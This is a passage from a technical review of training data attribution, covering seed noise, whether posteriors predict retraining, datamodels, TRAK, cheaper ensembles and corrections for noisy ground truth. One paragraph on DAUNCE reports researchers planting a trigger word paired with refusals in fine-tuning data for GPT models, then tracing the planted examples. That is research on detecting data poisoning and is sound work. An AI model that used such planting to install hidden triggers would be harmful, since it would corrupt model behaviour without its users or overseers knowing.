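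The choice between the two views should depend on how the attribution will be used. A team choosing data for its next model will train under a new seed, so it needs the average or the distribution across seeds. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly warns that the data that most shaped a model so far may not be the best data for training it further. But someone harmed by a deployed model is complaining about what that model did, so the attribution should explain the run that produced it, even if most other seeds would have produced a harmless model.

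Ilyas and Engstrom remark that a perfect single-model method would also work for distributional attribution, because averaging its predictions over seeds gives the average effect. This holds however the runs with and without the example are paired, since the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. Keeping the separate predictions would give the whole distribution for training without the example. But averaging could require many runs. If the average effect accounts for 5% of the variance, it takes about 80 runs for the averaged scores to correlate at 0.9 with the true average effects.

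Averaging over other training runs cannot recover what happened in a particular run. A developer who may later have to explain a particular model therefore has to save its initial weights, batch order and training code during training.

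## Whether a posterior describes what retraining would do

Measuring how one example changes the average outcome of training can take thousands of runs. A posterior could make those runs unnecessary, because its covariances give the effect of removing an example. This works only if the posterior responds to a missing example as the retraining distribution does. In the March 2026 version of *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. They expect their scores to predict retraining well if training by gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference, and they cite two papers in support.

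The hypothesis involves three distributions that are easy to confuse.

| Distribution | What it covers | What decides the share of each minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining distribution | Trained models from all seeds | How often training ends there |
| Posterior | All settings of the weights | The prior, the depth of the minimum and its width |
| Local posterior | Weights near one trained model | Distance from that model, as well as depth and width |

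The full posterior, the distribution of retraining outcomes and a local posterior can all differ, even in a model with one weight. Suppose the total training loss has two equally deep minima, one with curvature 100 and the other with curvature 1. With a flat prior, the posterior near each minimum is roughly a bell curve with width proportional to one over the square root of the curvature, so the narrow minimum gets 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of the probability. But if the initial weight is equally likely to fall on either side of the hill between the minima, and training only moves downhill, half of all runs end in the narrow minimum. A local posterior around one of those runs, with a strong enough penalty on distance from its final weight, puts essentially no probability on the wide minimum.

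### Gradient descent near one minimum

One of the two supporting papers is by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. It studies gradient descent with a constant step size, which first moves towards a minimum and then bounces around it because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. If the loss is nearly quadratic there and the gradient noise is normal and roughly constant, the weights eventually follow a bell curve. Its covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

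$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{B}\, C,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, $C$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples, $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ is the batch size.

With $n$ examples and a flat prior, the posterior near the same minimum has covariance $(nH)^{-1}$. Substituting this for $\Sigma$ makes the left side $\frac{2}{n} I$. The two distributions therefore match only if the noise is equally strong in every direction, so that $C = cI$, and the step size is $\eta = 2B/(nc)$. For 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and $c = 1$, this step size is 0.004. A step size of 0.04 would give the weights ten times the posterior variance. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states the same condition on the noise. Mandt and colleagues show how to match the posterior more closely when the condition fails, by rescaling the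 steps differently in different directions.

Their result describes sampling near one minimum. They say that the early search phase often violates their assumptions, and that the time a run needs to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it. The minimum a run ends in therefore depends mostly on the early phase, which the theory does not cover. Engineers also usually shrink the step size towards zero by the end of training, which stops the run from bouncing around the minimum, however wide the posterior is.

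These limits matter for Nguyen and colleagues, who treat five late checkpoints from each of ten runs as posterior samples. They describe the result as a mixture of bell curves, with a fixed number of samples from each. In a true posterior, the share of samples near each minimum would be proportional to what *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* calls its evidence, which depends on the minimum's depth and width. Small differences in width add up in a large network. If two equally deep minima differ in curvature by 1% in each of 1,000 directions, the flatter one gets about 145 times as much posterior probability. Ten equally weighted runs can't reproduce that ratio unless training favours flat minima to the same degree.

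### A million training runs

The other supporting paper, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), does look at where whole runs end up. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers one million times on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. Each run stopped once the network classified every training image correctly, and they recorded the labels it gave to 100 test images. There are about $10^{30}$ possible lists of 100 labels. They also drew a million lists from a Gaussian process that approximates the posterior of a very wide network.

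The two distributions agreed closely. A few tens of lists accounted for 90% of the probability under both, and a list's two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 lists that both methods found covered 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimisers, pictures of clothing and film reviews.

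The comparison was meant to explain why networks generalise, and for that purpose agreement within a factor of ten is close on a scale spanning 30 orders of magnitude. Attribution needs much more precision. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Gaussian process, a gap that is probably larger than the effect of removing one image in 10,000. The gap would cancel if it were the same with and without the image, but comparing the two distributions on one dataset can't show whether it is.

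This result is weak support for Bayesian influence functions for another reason. Mingard and colleagues also report that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so multiplying the images' individual error rates gives an accurate probability for several errors together. Two distributions with similar error rates will therefore give similar probabilities to whole lists of errors. A Bayesian influence is a covariance between losses, so it depends on the small departures from independence, which this comparison hardly tests.

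The neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent with tiny steps on a very wide network, did worse in the same experiments. Even with ten million draws, its lists covered only 65.8% of the training runs. Tailor and colleagues base information loss on a related kernel, though they compute theirs from a trained network of ordinary width.

### Sampling a full posterior

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues sampled the posterior without the wide-network approximation, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the weights as a particle sliding over the loss surface and computes every gradient on the full dataset. For a 20-layer image classifier and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, each posterior sample required 70,248 full-dataset gradients. The three chains ran on 512 specialised processors and used as much computation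 as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

The table compares the average predictions of several methods with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The first two columns of figures give the share of images for which the method and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo choose the same class. The last column gives the average distance between their class probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match. The first row compares one chain with the other two.

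| Method | Agreement, test images | Agreement, corrupted images | Distance, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 94.0% | 86.0% | 0.074 |
| Langevin dynamics | 91.5% | 78.0% | 0.110 |
| Ensemble of 50 trained models | 91.5% | 79.3% | 0.115 |
| One trained model | 85.5% | 72.0% | 0.190 |

The ensemble came about as close to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as Langevin dynamics did, although only Langevin dynamics is designed to sample a posterior. This is the best evidence for treating separate training runs as posterior samples. But it concerns averages over models, and two distributions can have the same average prediction even if their individual models vary in different ways. The averages also diverged on corrupted images, where the ensemble was right 77.0% of the time and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 70.9%. The setup also suited the comparison better than most training does. Izmailov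 and colleagues left out random distortions of the images and replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on others in the batch, because both are hard to represent in a posterior.

Even this computation didn't cover the whole posterior. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the published draws and counted how often all three chains predicted the same class. The chains agreed on 90% of the ordinary test images but on fewer than 60% for some kinds of corruption. When Sharma and colleagues made artificial chains by resampling the first one, agreement stayed above 94%, so the limited number of draws can't explain the difference, and the real chains had explored different parts of the posterior. The true posterior could therefore be closer to the ensemble, or further from it, than it appears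 in the table.

One finding by Izmailov and colleagues favours methods that start from a single model. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, samples from a single chain varied nearly as much as samples from all three chains combined. They infer that one connected region of weights can contain models that behave very differently. A local posterior could include some of that variety, but only if its penalty let the chain travel far enough.

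### Which temperature?

A temperature $T$ changes how sharply a posterior concentrates on low-loss weights:

$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}.$$

The ordinary posterior has $T = 1$. Wenzel and colleagues argued in 2020 that networks need a "cold" posterior, with $T$ below 1, to predict well, and that the ordinary posterior does worse than a single trained model. If so, ordinary training is unlikely to be sampling from the ordinary posterior. Izmailov and colleagues dispute this, tracing most of the effect to random distortions of the training images. The effect disappeared when they switched these off, and on film reviews $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried. Their explanation seems right for these models, but the problem largely remains for anyone attributing the behaviour of an image classifier trained with such distortions.

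Temperature has little effect on influence within one nearly quadratic minimum. The influence is minus the covariance divided by $T$, and the main part of the covariance is proportional to $T$, so $T$ cancels. But the relative probability of different minima depends exponentially on $1/T$. If two minima are equally wide and one has a total loss lower by 1, it is 2.7 times as probable as the other at $T = 1$ and 22,000 times as probable at $T = 0.1$.

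The attribution experiments made the posterior hotter, not colder. On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues weighted the training loss as if there were 200 images instead of 47,500, which amounts to a temperature of nearly 240 for the loss. A strong penalty on distance kept the chain from drifting away. Such a distribution may still be useful for attribution, but we can't infer much about it from studies of the ordinary posterior. Better samplers won't settle whether a posterior describes retraining either, because even a perfect sampler could be sampling a distribution that doesn't resemble retraining. The benchmark by Hitchcock and Hoogland doesn't address this, since it tests how well an algorithm samples a chosen local posterior.

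### What a local posterior omits

The two-part decomposition of covariance from the theory of influence during training also applies to separate minima. By the law of total covariance, the covariance between an example's loss and a measurement is the average covariance within minima plus a part that comes from differences between minima. A local posterior around one minimum contains no information about the second part.

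Suppose there are two equally probable minima, and the covariance inside each is 0.01. In the first, the average loss is 0.2 on the example and 1.0 on the query. In the second, these losses are 0.6 and 0.4. The part between minima is then

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times (0.2 - 0.6) \times (1.0 - 0.4) = -0.06,$$

and the total is $-0.05$. The local posterior predicts that removing the example raises the query loss by 0.01, so the example seems helpful. The full posterior predicts that removing it lowers the query loss by 0.05, so the example seems harmful.

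The reason is that removing the example makes the second minimum more probable. Models in that minimum fit the example worse, and this no longer lowers their posterior probability. The odds of the second minimum rise by a factor of about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$, which raises its probability from 50% to 60%, and its models do better on the query.

It is tempting to conclude that the full posterior is right and the local one wrong, but retraining need not follow either. Real training doesn't have to choose minima in proportion to the posterior, and it doesn't have to change its choices as the posterior does when an example disappears. If removing the example sends a fraction $s$ of all runs from the first minimum to the second, the average query loss changes by about

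$$0.01 - 0.6\,s.$$

If the early steps of training determine which minimum training reaches, and the example is not used in those steps, $s$ is zero and the local posterior gives the right answer. The sign changes once $s$ exceeds 1.7%. Such small shifts are hard to detect, since it takes about 5,000 independent runs with the example and 5,000 without for a 2% shift to equal two standard errors.

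The swapped-passage experiment in *Learned, Then Lost* suggests that $s$ may be small for a language model with a fixed seed, since the altered runs stayed in the same basin as the unaltered ones. But the experiment had only 24 altered runs, and if 2% of such runs switched basins, there would still be a 62% chance of seeing no switch in 24.

Leaving out other minima is reasonable when explaining one particular model, provided the run would have reached the same minimum without the example. Leaving them out is an approximation that needs testing when predicting an average over new seeds.

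### Influence functions as small shifts

Influence functions have the same limitation when one uses them, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues do, to shift each trained model slightly from its own minimum. Averaging over many seeds includes many minima but keeps the share of models in each one fixed. In the two-minima example, the averaged prediction would be close to 0.01 however many models one trains, if the losses are nearly linear within each minimum.

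Their theorem about Boltzmann distributions doesn't remove the limitation, because it assumes that the removed example has the same loss at every global minimum, which makes the part of the covariance between those minima zero. The theorem almost certainly needs some such assumption. With inverse temperature $\beta = n$, removing an example whose loss differs by 0.4 between two minima changes their odds by a factor of 1.5. With $\beta = 10n$, the factor is $e^4 \approx 55$, and in the theorem's limit it is infinite. Removing the example would then put all the probability on one minimum, which no small shift of each model could reproduce.

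Still, small shifts can capture part of the effect of removing training data. On UCI Concrete, shifting models by unrolled differentiation brought them closer to models retrained without a tenth of the data. That result doesn't show how much of the remaining error came from runs switching to other minima, and larger networks could behave differently.

### An experiment that would decide

The direct test compares posterior covariances with average changes over many retrained seeds, one example at a time. The LDS results for Bayesian influence functions can't replace this test because they concern large random subsets. On CIFAR-10, the covariance also did about as well as EK-FAC, which doesn't rely on the assumption that training samples from a posterior, so good scores are weak evidence for the hypothesis. Kreer and colleagues call thousands of leave-one-out retrainings computationally prohibitive,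 which is true for large models but not for small ones.

UCI Concrete would be a good place to start, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues have retrained networks on it and Izmailov and colleagues have sampled the posterior of a smaller network on it. The retraining and the sampling would need to use the same network and loss, with a prior that matches the weight decay used in training. If a typical effect is a tenth of the standard deviation between seeds, 800 independent runs on each dataset would give a standard error of half the effect. Testing 50 examples would then take 40,800 short runs, each of which could be used for all the queries. The sampling would also have to be longer than in the earlier Concrete experiment, which kept about 90 draws. Even if those draws were independent, a correlation estimated from them would have a standard error of about 0.1.

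For each example and query, one would compare the average change after retraining with three predictions: the local covariance averaged over many trained models, the covariance under the full posterior, and the averaged influence function. Reweighting the posterior draws to remove the example completely would also separate errors in the first-order estimate from errors in the posterior itself.

If the local covariance predicted the changes and the full posterior did not, runs would seem to reach the same minima when retrained without an example. If only the full posterior predicted them, the differences between minima would matter, and a sampler that stays near one trained model would be unsuitable for predicting new runs. If both failed but shifts computed from the actual training steps predicted the changes, treating training as approximate Bayesian inference would be too inaccurate for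 attribution, at least in this network.

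## What ensembles buy and what they cost

Checking a posterior against retraining on UCI Concrete would require training a tiny network about 40,000 times. Other attribution approaches also train many models, but for different purposes, and the number of runs needed can vary widely with the purpose.

| Purpose | What one trains | What one gets |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a true average outcome | Several seeds on the same subset of the data | A target for testing attribution methods |
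| Steadying attribution scores | Several models, each with its own scores | Scores that depend less on one run |
| Measuring effects directly | One model on each of many random subsets | An estimated effect for every example, by regression |

One experiment can combine these purposes. Park and colleagues trained one set of models to find the average outcomes on their subsets, then used up to 100 others to compute the scores they were testing.

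### Regressing outcomes on subsets

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, look for a simple formula that predicts the outcome of training from a list of the examples in the training set. The formula ignores what the examples contain and uses only which ones are present. For one query, a linear datamodel predicts the measurement after training on a subset $S$ as

$$\tau_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \tau_i,$$

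so $\tau_i$ is the estimated effect of including example $i$. To find these coefficients, one trains a model on each of $M$ random subsets $S_j$, records the measurements $m_j$, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \Big(m_j - \tau_0 - \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Big)^2 + \kappa \sum_i |\tau_i|.$$

The last term sets most coefficients to exactly zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on few training examples. A regression fitted to 300,000 models without this term predicted new outcomes less accurately than one fitted to 10,000 models with it.

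Those 300,000 models were ResNet-9 classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. With optimised code, one model took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, and a machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 a day, or the whole set in about a week. The same models can be used for every query, because each can be run on all 60,000 images. Ilyas and colleagues trained about four million networks in total, including those for other subset sizes and a second dataset of satellite pictures, and published the networks' predictions.

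On new subsets, the linear predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual outcomes, which were averaged over 100 models per subset. This figure pools many test images, so differences between easy and hard images contribute to it, but the relationship was also strong within the individual images plotted. The predicted and actual changes from removing between 10 and 1,280 deliberately chosen images had a correlation of 0.96.

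This let them search for small groups of training images on which a prediction depends. They estimated that, for about a fifth of 300 test images, removing fewer than 40 training images would make retrained models wrong on average. They then retrained models without the estimated groups and confirmed that the groups were large enough to cause this error for over 90% of the 300.

A coefficient describes the effect of adding an example to a random half of the data, which can differ from the effect of deleting it from the full dataset. A picture of a plane against a blue sky may hardly matter among hundreds of similar pictures, but it matters more in a subset that contains few of them. Ilyas and colleagues found that small subsets reveal the influence of large groups of images, while large subsets reveal the influence of a few unusual ones. The subset size is therefore part of the definition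 of influence, as the strength of localisation is for a Bayesian influence function.

### Averaging scores over models

In 2021, *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* averaged attribution scores over training runs. Two years later, TRAK made averaging a built-in step, aiming to match datamodels with far fewer runs.

TRAK also trains each model on a different random half of the data, which helps with duplicates. If a dataset contains two copies of an image, removing one has little effect on a model trained on both. But about half of the models trained on one copy were not trained on the other, and in those models that copy gets full credit. The average score across models is then close to the quantity that a datamodel estimates.

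The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10, on QNLI (a test of whether a sentence answers a question) and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Data | TRAK, models | TRAK, LDS | Datamodels, models | Datamodels, LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 0.145 |

On ImageNet, TRAK took two days of GPU time and the datamodels took a year. Datamodels keep improving with more runs and can overtake TRAK, so this comparison doesn't show them at their best, but few people have enough compute for that many runs.

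Averaging removes only the random part of a method's error. For example, Park and colleagues averaged TracIn over 20 models on CIFAR-10, the same number used for TRAK, and it still scored only 0.056.

Most of the compute for such an ensemble goes into training. With 20 models, 50,000 training images and 2,000 queries, TRAK needs about a million gradients to compute its scores. Training the 20 models takes about 12 million gradients if each model makes 24 passes over half of the images. To reduce this compute, researchers looked for ways to avoid training the models independently.

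### Cheaper substitutes for independent runs

One of the two ensemble methods proposed in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves dropout on after training. Dropout switches off different parts of a single trained model each time, which produces many slightly different networks, and the method averages the attribution scores over them.

With TRAK, five trained models with dropout scored higher than 25 independent models without it on MNIST and on two classes of CIFAR-10, with 80% less training. For a model that generates piano music, a single trained model with dropout beat ten independent ones. The method still has to compute gradients for every network altered by dropout, which can take longer than before. A variant made for TRAK reuses the original model's gradients and runs only forward passes through the altered networks. This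 roughly halved the time to compute scores, with little loss of accuracy.

Deng and colleagues' other substitute uses LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while leaving its original weights unchanged. They trained one music model and fine-tuned three sets of added matrices, each on a random half of the data. The result was about as accurate as five independent models, with 78.4% less training time, 60.5% less time for computing scores and 79.6% fewer weights to store.

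This result is surprising because networks made from one trained model share the peculiarities of its training run. Perhaps much of the noise in TRAK's scores comes from taking gradients at one exact setting of the weights, and small changes to the weights are enough to average it out. Each experiment used only 5,000 training examples, and the ground truth used only one model for each of 50 subsets, so it is too early to assume that the savings carry over to large models.

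Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, go further and dispense with gradients when computing scores. They make many altered copies of one trained model and measure how the losses on two examples vary together across the copies:

1. Draw a random subset of the training data, and a random number $\xi_i$ between 0 and 1 for each example in it.
2. Continue training the model on a loss that uses these numbers to strengthen or weaken each example's pull on the weights.
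3. Repeat this to get $K$ copies, and record each copy's loss on every training example and query.
4. Compute the correlation between each example's losses and each query's.

If the loss is nearly quadratic around the trained weights and every example is in the subset, the random numbers shift a copy's weights by

$$H^{-1}\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (2\xi_i - 1)\, \nabla L(z_i).$$

The shifts average to zero. When the gradients vary most in the directions where the loss curves most, as they do for a well-fitted probability model, the covariance of the shifts is proportional to $H^{-1}$. The covariance between two losses is then proportional to the influence function. (The derivation gives $2\xi_i - 1$ a variance of 1 instead of 1/3, but this rescales all the scores equally.) The Bayesian influence function uses a similar covariance, but its sampler needs many more draws.

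On CIFAR-10, the method had an LDS of 0.130, about the same as EK-FAC in the same test. Pan and colleagues fitted the curve $0.16\,(1 - e^{-0.085K})$ to the scores for different numbers of copies, $K$. On this curve, the score reaches half its maximum with 8 copies and 0.13 with 20.

The ceiling of 0.16 is uncertain, because averaging normally approaches its limit more slowly than an exponential curve does. Scores from so few copies are also very noisy. With 20 copies, the correlation between two unrelated losses has a standard deviation of about 0.23. Much of this noise can cancel when the LDS adds up the scores of thousands of examples, but it remains in the score of a single example.

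The method is attractive mainly because it needs only losses and a way to fine-tune. Pan and colleagues used it on OpenAI's GPT models, which they could fine-tune but not inspect. They planted a trigger word in 500 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples and paired it with a refusal. For the randomly chosen refusals they show, the top-ranked examples included planted ones. The demonstration is promising but small, and because it concerns fine-tuning data they supplied themselves, it does not show that an outsider could trace a closed model's answers to its original training data.

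They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 mathematics problems and removed up to 3,000 of the highest-ranked. Accuracy fell further than when they used LoGra, an influence method that compresses gradients, to choose the problems. Both this method and that of Deng and colleagues can help steady scores, but altered copies of one model can't show how much a new training run would differ.

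### Noise in the ground truth

An attribution method can score poorly on the LDS because its predictions are wrong or because the outcomes are noisy. Vary and colleagues separate the two effects with the formula quoted earlier, in which seed noise multiplies the true correlation by $1/\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$. The noise lowers the correlation because it increases the variance of the outcomes without changing their covariance with the predictions. Spearman had published this idea by 1904. The table shows the fraction of the true correlation that remains at the median noise-to-signal ratios, which were 3.43 on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 small on WikiText-2 (text from Wikipedia) and 0.19 for BERT on QNLI.

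| Seeds per subset | CIFAR-10 | WikiText-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Adding more subsets doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the reduced correlation more precise. For the two language models, five seeds per subset are nearly enough. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is still 8% too low with twenty seeds per subset, which would require 2,000 runs for the usual 100 subsets.

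Two seeds per subset are enough to remove the bias. Half the squared difference between two runs on the same subset estimates the noise variance, and averaging over subsets makes the estimate precise. One then subtracts this estimate from the observed variance of the outcomes.

Suppose the true averages have variance 1 and the noise in each seed has variance 3.43. Two-seed averages then have variance $1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715$, so a method with a true correlation of 0.60 has a measured correlation of 0.36. We can calculate the noise variance from the differences between paired runs. Subtracting half of it from 2.715 leaves the true variance of 1, and the corrected correlation is $0.36 \times \sqrt{2.715} \approx 0.60$.

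The correction also makes accuracy improve faster as runs are added. If one simply averages over seeds, the extra runs must be split between more subsets and more seeds, and the error bound that Vary and colleagues prove shrinks with the cube root of the number of runs. With the correction, it shrinks with the square root, so halving the bound takes four times as many runs instead of eight. On CIFAR-10, the corrected score from two seeds had much less bias than the uncorrected score from twenty.

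Many published scores use five seeds without correction, so Vary and colleagues also show how to reproduce such a score from two seeds. They correct the correlation, then add back the noise that five seeds would have left. For the same accuracy, this took 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer runs than training five seeds.

Going from five seeds to two on the same subsets would save a factor of 2.5. The larger savings probably arise because their calculation starts from ordinary correlations and converts them to rank correlations at the end. A rank correlation computed from few subsets is too low on average. If the true value is $\rho$ and $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, which counts how often two lists put a pair of subsets in the same order, its average over draws of $M$ subsets is

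$$\frac{(M-2)\rho + 3\tau}{M+1}.$$

If the data are normally distributed and the true rank correlation is 0.60, the Kendall correlation is about 0.42. The estimated rank correlation then averages 0.55 with ten subsets and 0.595 with 100.

Solving the formula for $\rho$ removes this bias too. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction gave the same accuracy as 96 without it, and even four subsets came within about 3% of the score from 300. So few subsets are enough only because the score is an average over 2,000 queries, and four are almost useless for measuring how well a method does on one query.

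### Forecasting a larger ensemble

Attribution scores have noise of their own, and it weakens the correlation in the same way. Let $c$ be the variance of a method's predictions that comes from the particular model it examined, divided by the variance of its average predictions. With $E$ models in the ensemble and $R$ seeds per subset,

$$\text{measured correlation} \approx \frac{\text{correlation without noise}}{\sqrt{(1 + \lambda/R)(1 + c/E)}}.$$

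A method whose average predictions have a correlation of 0.60 with the true averages could therefore score only 0.16 on CIFAR-10 with one seed, one model and $c = 2$. Using more seeds or the two-seed correction would improve the measurement, and adding models to the ensemble would improve the method itself.

The disagreement between two members of an ensemble is enough to estimate $c$, so one can forecast what a larger ensemble would score before training it. Going from $K$ models to $E$ multiplies the noise-corrected correlation by

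$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c/K}{1 + c/E}}.$$

If two models reach 0.30 and $c = 2$, then ten should reach 0.39, and no number of models should get above 0.42. Vary and colleagues tested such forecasts for EK-FAC against ensembles of up to 30 models. Forecasts from two members were within 0.008 of the measured scores on CIFAR-10 and QNLI and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. TRAK's single-model scores on CIFAR-10 were so noisy that the forecast had to start from five members.

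The same arithmetic applies to older results. TRAK's LDS of 0.271 on CIFAR-10 was measured with five seeds per subset. If the noise in the ground truth was as strong as Vary and colleagues found for a similar classifier, the score would have been about 0.35 without it. Most of the gap between TRAK's score and a perfect score would still remain.

### The runs needed for one example

These savings apply to testing a method on large subsets. Measuring the effect of one example by retraining is much harder, as the CIFAR-10 ratio shows.

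Based on the earlier estimate from that ratio, a typical training image has an effect of about 0.005 times the standard deviation between seeds. The estimate assumes that the effects of the 50,000 training images add up.

Now train $R$ models with the image and $R$ without it, all with independent seeds. Suppose we want a test that wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time when there is none (5% significance) and finds a real one 80% of the time (80% power). The number of runs on each side is

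$$R = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\text{effect}^2},$$

which comes to about 670,000 for a typical image. On eight GPUs at the speed that Ilyas and colleagues achieved, allowing twice as long for the full dataset as for half of it, the 1.3 million runs would take more than two months.

An effect 100 times as large, half a standard deviation, needs only 67 runs on each side, or about ten minutes on the same machine. Influence probably varies enough between images for such differences to matter. If 1% of the images accounted for all the variance, each would have an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations, and 6,700 runs on each side would be enough. Using the same seeds on both sides could reduce the number of runs further.

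Testing every image separately would take 50,000 times as many runs that leave out an image, or about 34 billion. A regression on random halves of the training set avoids this, because each run contributes to the estimate for every image. Each image is in half of the runs, so $N$ runs provide a comparison of $N/2$ runs with the image and $N/2$ without it, for all the images at once. The variance of an estimated effect is about $4/N$, the same as if all $N$ runs were devoted to one image.

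The regression also has to separate the effects of 50,000 images, which takes about one extra run per image. The total is then about 1.4 million runs (28 per image), hardly more than the 1.3 million needed to test one image. The same 1.4 million runs can be used for every query.

Testing 50,000 images at 5% significance would also pick out about 2,500 of them even if none had any effect. Limiting the chance of even one false finding to 5% requires a much stricter threshold for each image, which raises the total to about 5.7 million runs.

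Under the same assumptions, a plain regression on the 300,000 models of Ilyas and colleagues could detect, at the 5% level, effects a little over twice the typical size. Their own regression, which penalizes nonzero coefficients, should do better if most effects are close to zero.

All these numbers are rough because they assume that effects add up, use the median query, and take the noise from models trained on half the data. They also apply only to measuring effects by retraining, where the difference between two models includes all the noise from their different seeds. Differentiating through a training run estimates the example's effect in that run without this noise, so averaging is needed only because the effect varies from run to run.

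In the earlier calculation, where the average effect accounted for 5% of the variance in scores, averaging took about 80 seeds. MAGIC uses three to five times the compute of a training run per query and seed, so scoring all the examples on one query would take the compute of 240 to 400 training runs. For a handful of queries, the total is far less than a million runs, but this approach assumes that the derivatives accurately predict the effects of deleting single examples.

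### Models trained only once

A company that trains a large language model only once cannot measure an example's effect on the average outcome, because that requires several runs. It also can't measure the variation between seeds, so it can't tell whether an estimated effect is distinguishable from noise. Altered copies of the model show only how the scores vary near its final weights, and *f-INE* has the same limitation when it collects its values within one run. The company can still explain its one run by differentiating through it, if it kept the necessary records and can overcome the difficulties with long runs.

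The low ratios for GPT-2 and BERT can't be used to estimate the noise in such a model, because those runs started from the same pretrained weights. For GPT-2, the seed changed only the data order and the dropout.

Another option is to train smaller models several times and assume that the data affect the large one in a similar way. Even then, ensembles tend to be small. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used TRAK to score 80 million training examples for language models but had enough compute for only three models of each size. It used such scores to choose training data for a model with 760 million weights. Data selection may tolerate some noise because it depends on the combined effect of many examples, but three models are too few to establish the effect of a single example.

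The public collection *PolyPythias* offers about ten pretraining runs for each of its model sizes. Researchers can use these runs to average attribution scores and to estimate how much a measurement varies between runs, but not to see what happens when a document is missing. If someone trained ten more models of one size without a particular document, comparing them with the existing ten would reliably detect only effects of at least 1.3 times the standard deviation between seeds.

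The published measurements from Vary and colleagues cover changes in the data. Anyone can use them to test a new attribution method on the same queries without retraining, but answering a different question about the models would require training them again.

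## Whether attribution to single examples survives

By the earlier estimates, a typical CIFAR-10 image changes a test loss by about half a percent of the standard deviation between seeds, and confirming this for one image would take more than a million training runs. There are four answers to whether attribution to single examples still makes sense:

- Mlodozeniec and colleagues think that it does. One example has a definite average effect even when single runs hide it, just as a coin can be slightly biased even if ten tosses wouldn't reveal it.
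- Nguyen and colleagues would keep it only for pairs of training example and query whose effect exceeds the noise. The best argument for this is practical, since an effect that disappears when someone retrains the model is a poor explanation of what the model does.
- Others would attribute behaviour only to groups of examples. Removing more examples usually has a larger effect, while the noise between seeds stays about the same. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds that most applications, such as data selection, are about groups anyway.
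- Ilyas and Engstrom would fix the run. If the random choices are the same with and without the example, even a small effect has no seed noise to hide in.

### "Not broken, just noisy"

Earlier work found that influence functions fail to predict leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that one should expect a low correlation even from a good method when training is very noisy. They tested this on the small Concrete network with a single query. They removed training examples one at a time, retrained many times without each, and compared the network's output on the query with unrolled differentiation's prediction. The retrained models had different seeds from the original ones, so shared initial weights can't explain any agreement.

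The correlation between predictions and outcomes was close to zero for single runs but approached 90% for averages over hundreds of seeds. The predicted averages were also closer to the true ones than the average of the original models, which would be the natural guess if single examples had no effect.

The earlier formula for seed noise, $1/\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$, supports their reading. Here $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance of the true average effects across the removed examples. If perfect predictions have a correlation of 0.9 at 300 seeds, $\lambda$ is about 70, and the correlation for single runs would be 0.12. Both results could therefore come from the same accurate predictions.

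A $\lambda$ of 70 means that a typical effect is about 12% of the standard deviation between seeds, which is plausible for a dataset of about 1,000 concrete mixtures. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the effect is half a percent of that standard deviation, and a correlation of 0.9 would take about 170,000 retrainings per image. "Just noisy" is a fair description of the Concrete experiment, but on a large dataset the noise can make the claim impossible to check. A few examples with large effects can produce a high correlation by themselves, so the 90% correlation doesn't show that the method orders the weak examples correctly.

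### A target, an estimate and a ranking

Part of the disagreement comes from not separating whether a method has a clearly defined target, whether it estimates that target accurately, and whether its ranking is good enough for some purpose, such as finding wrong labels. Averaging over seeds gives leave-one-out effects a clear target but doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate or a useful ranking.

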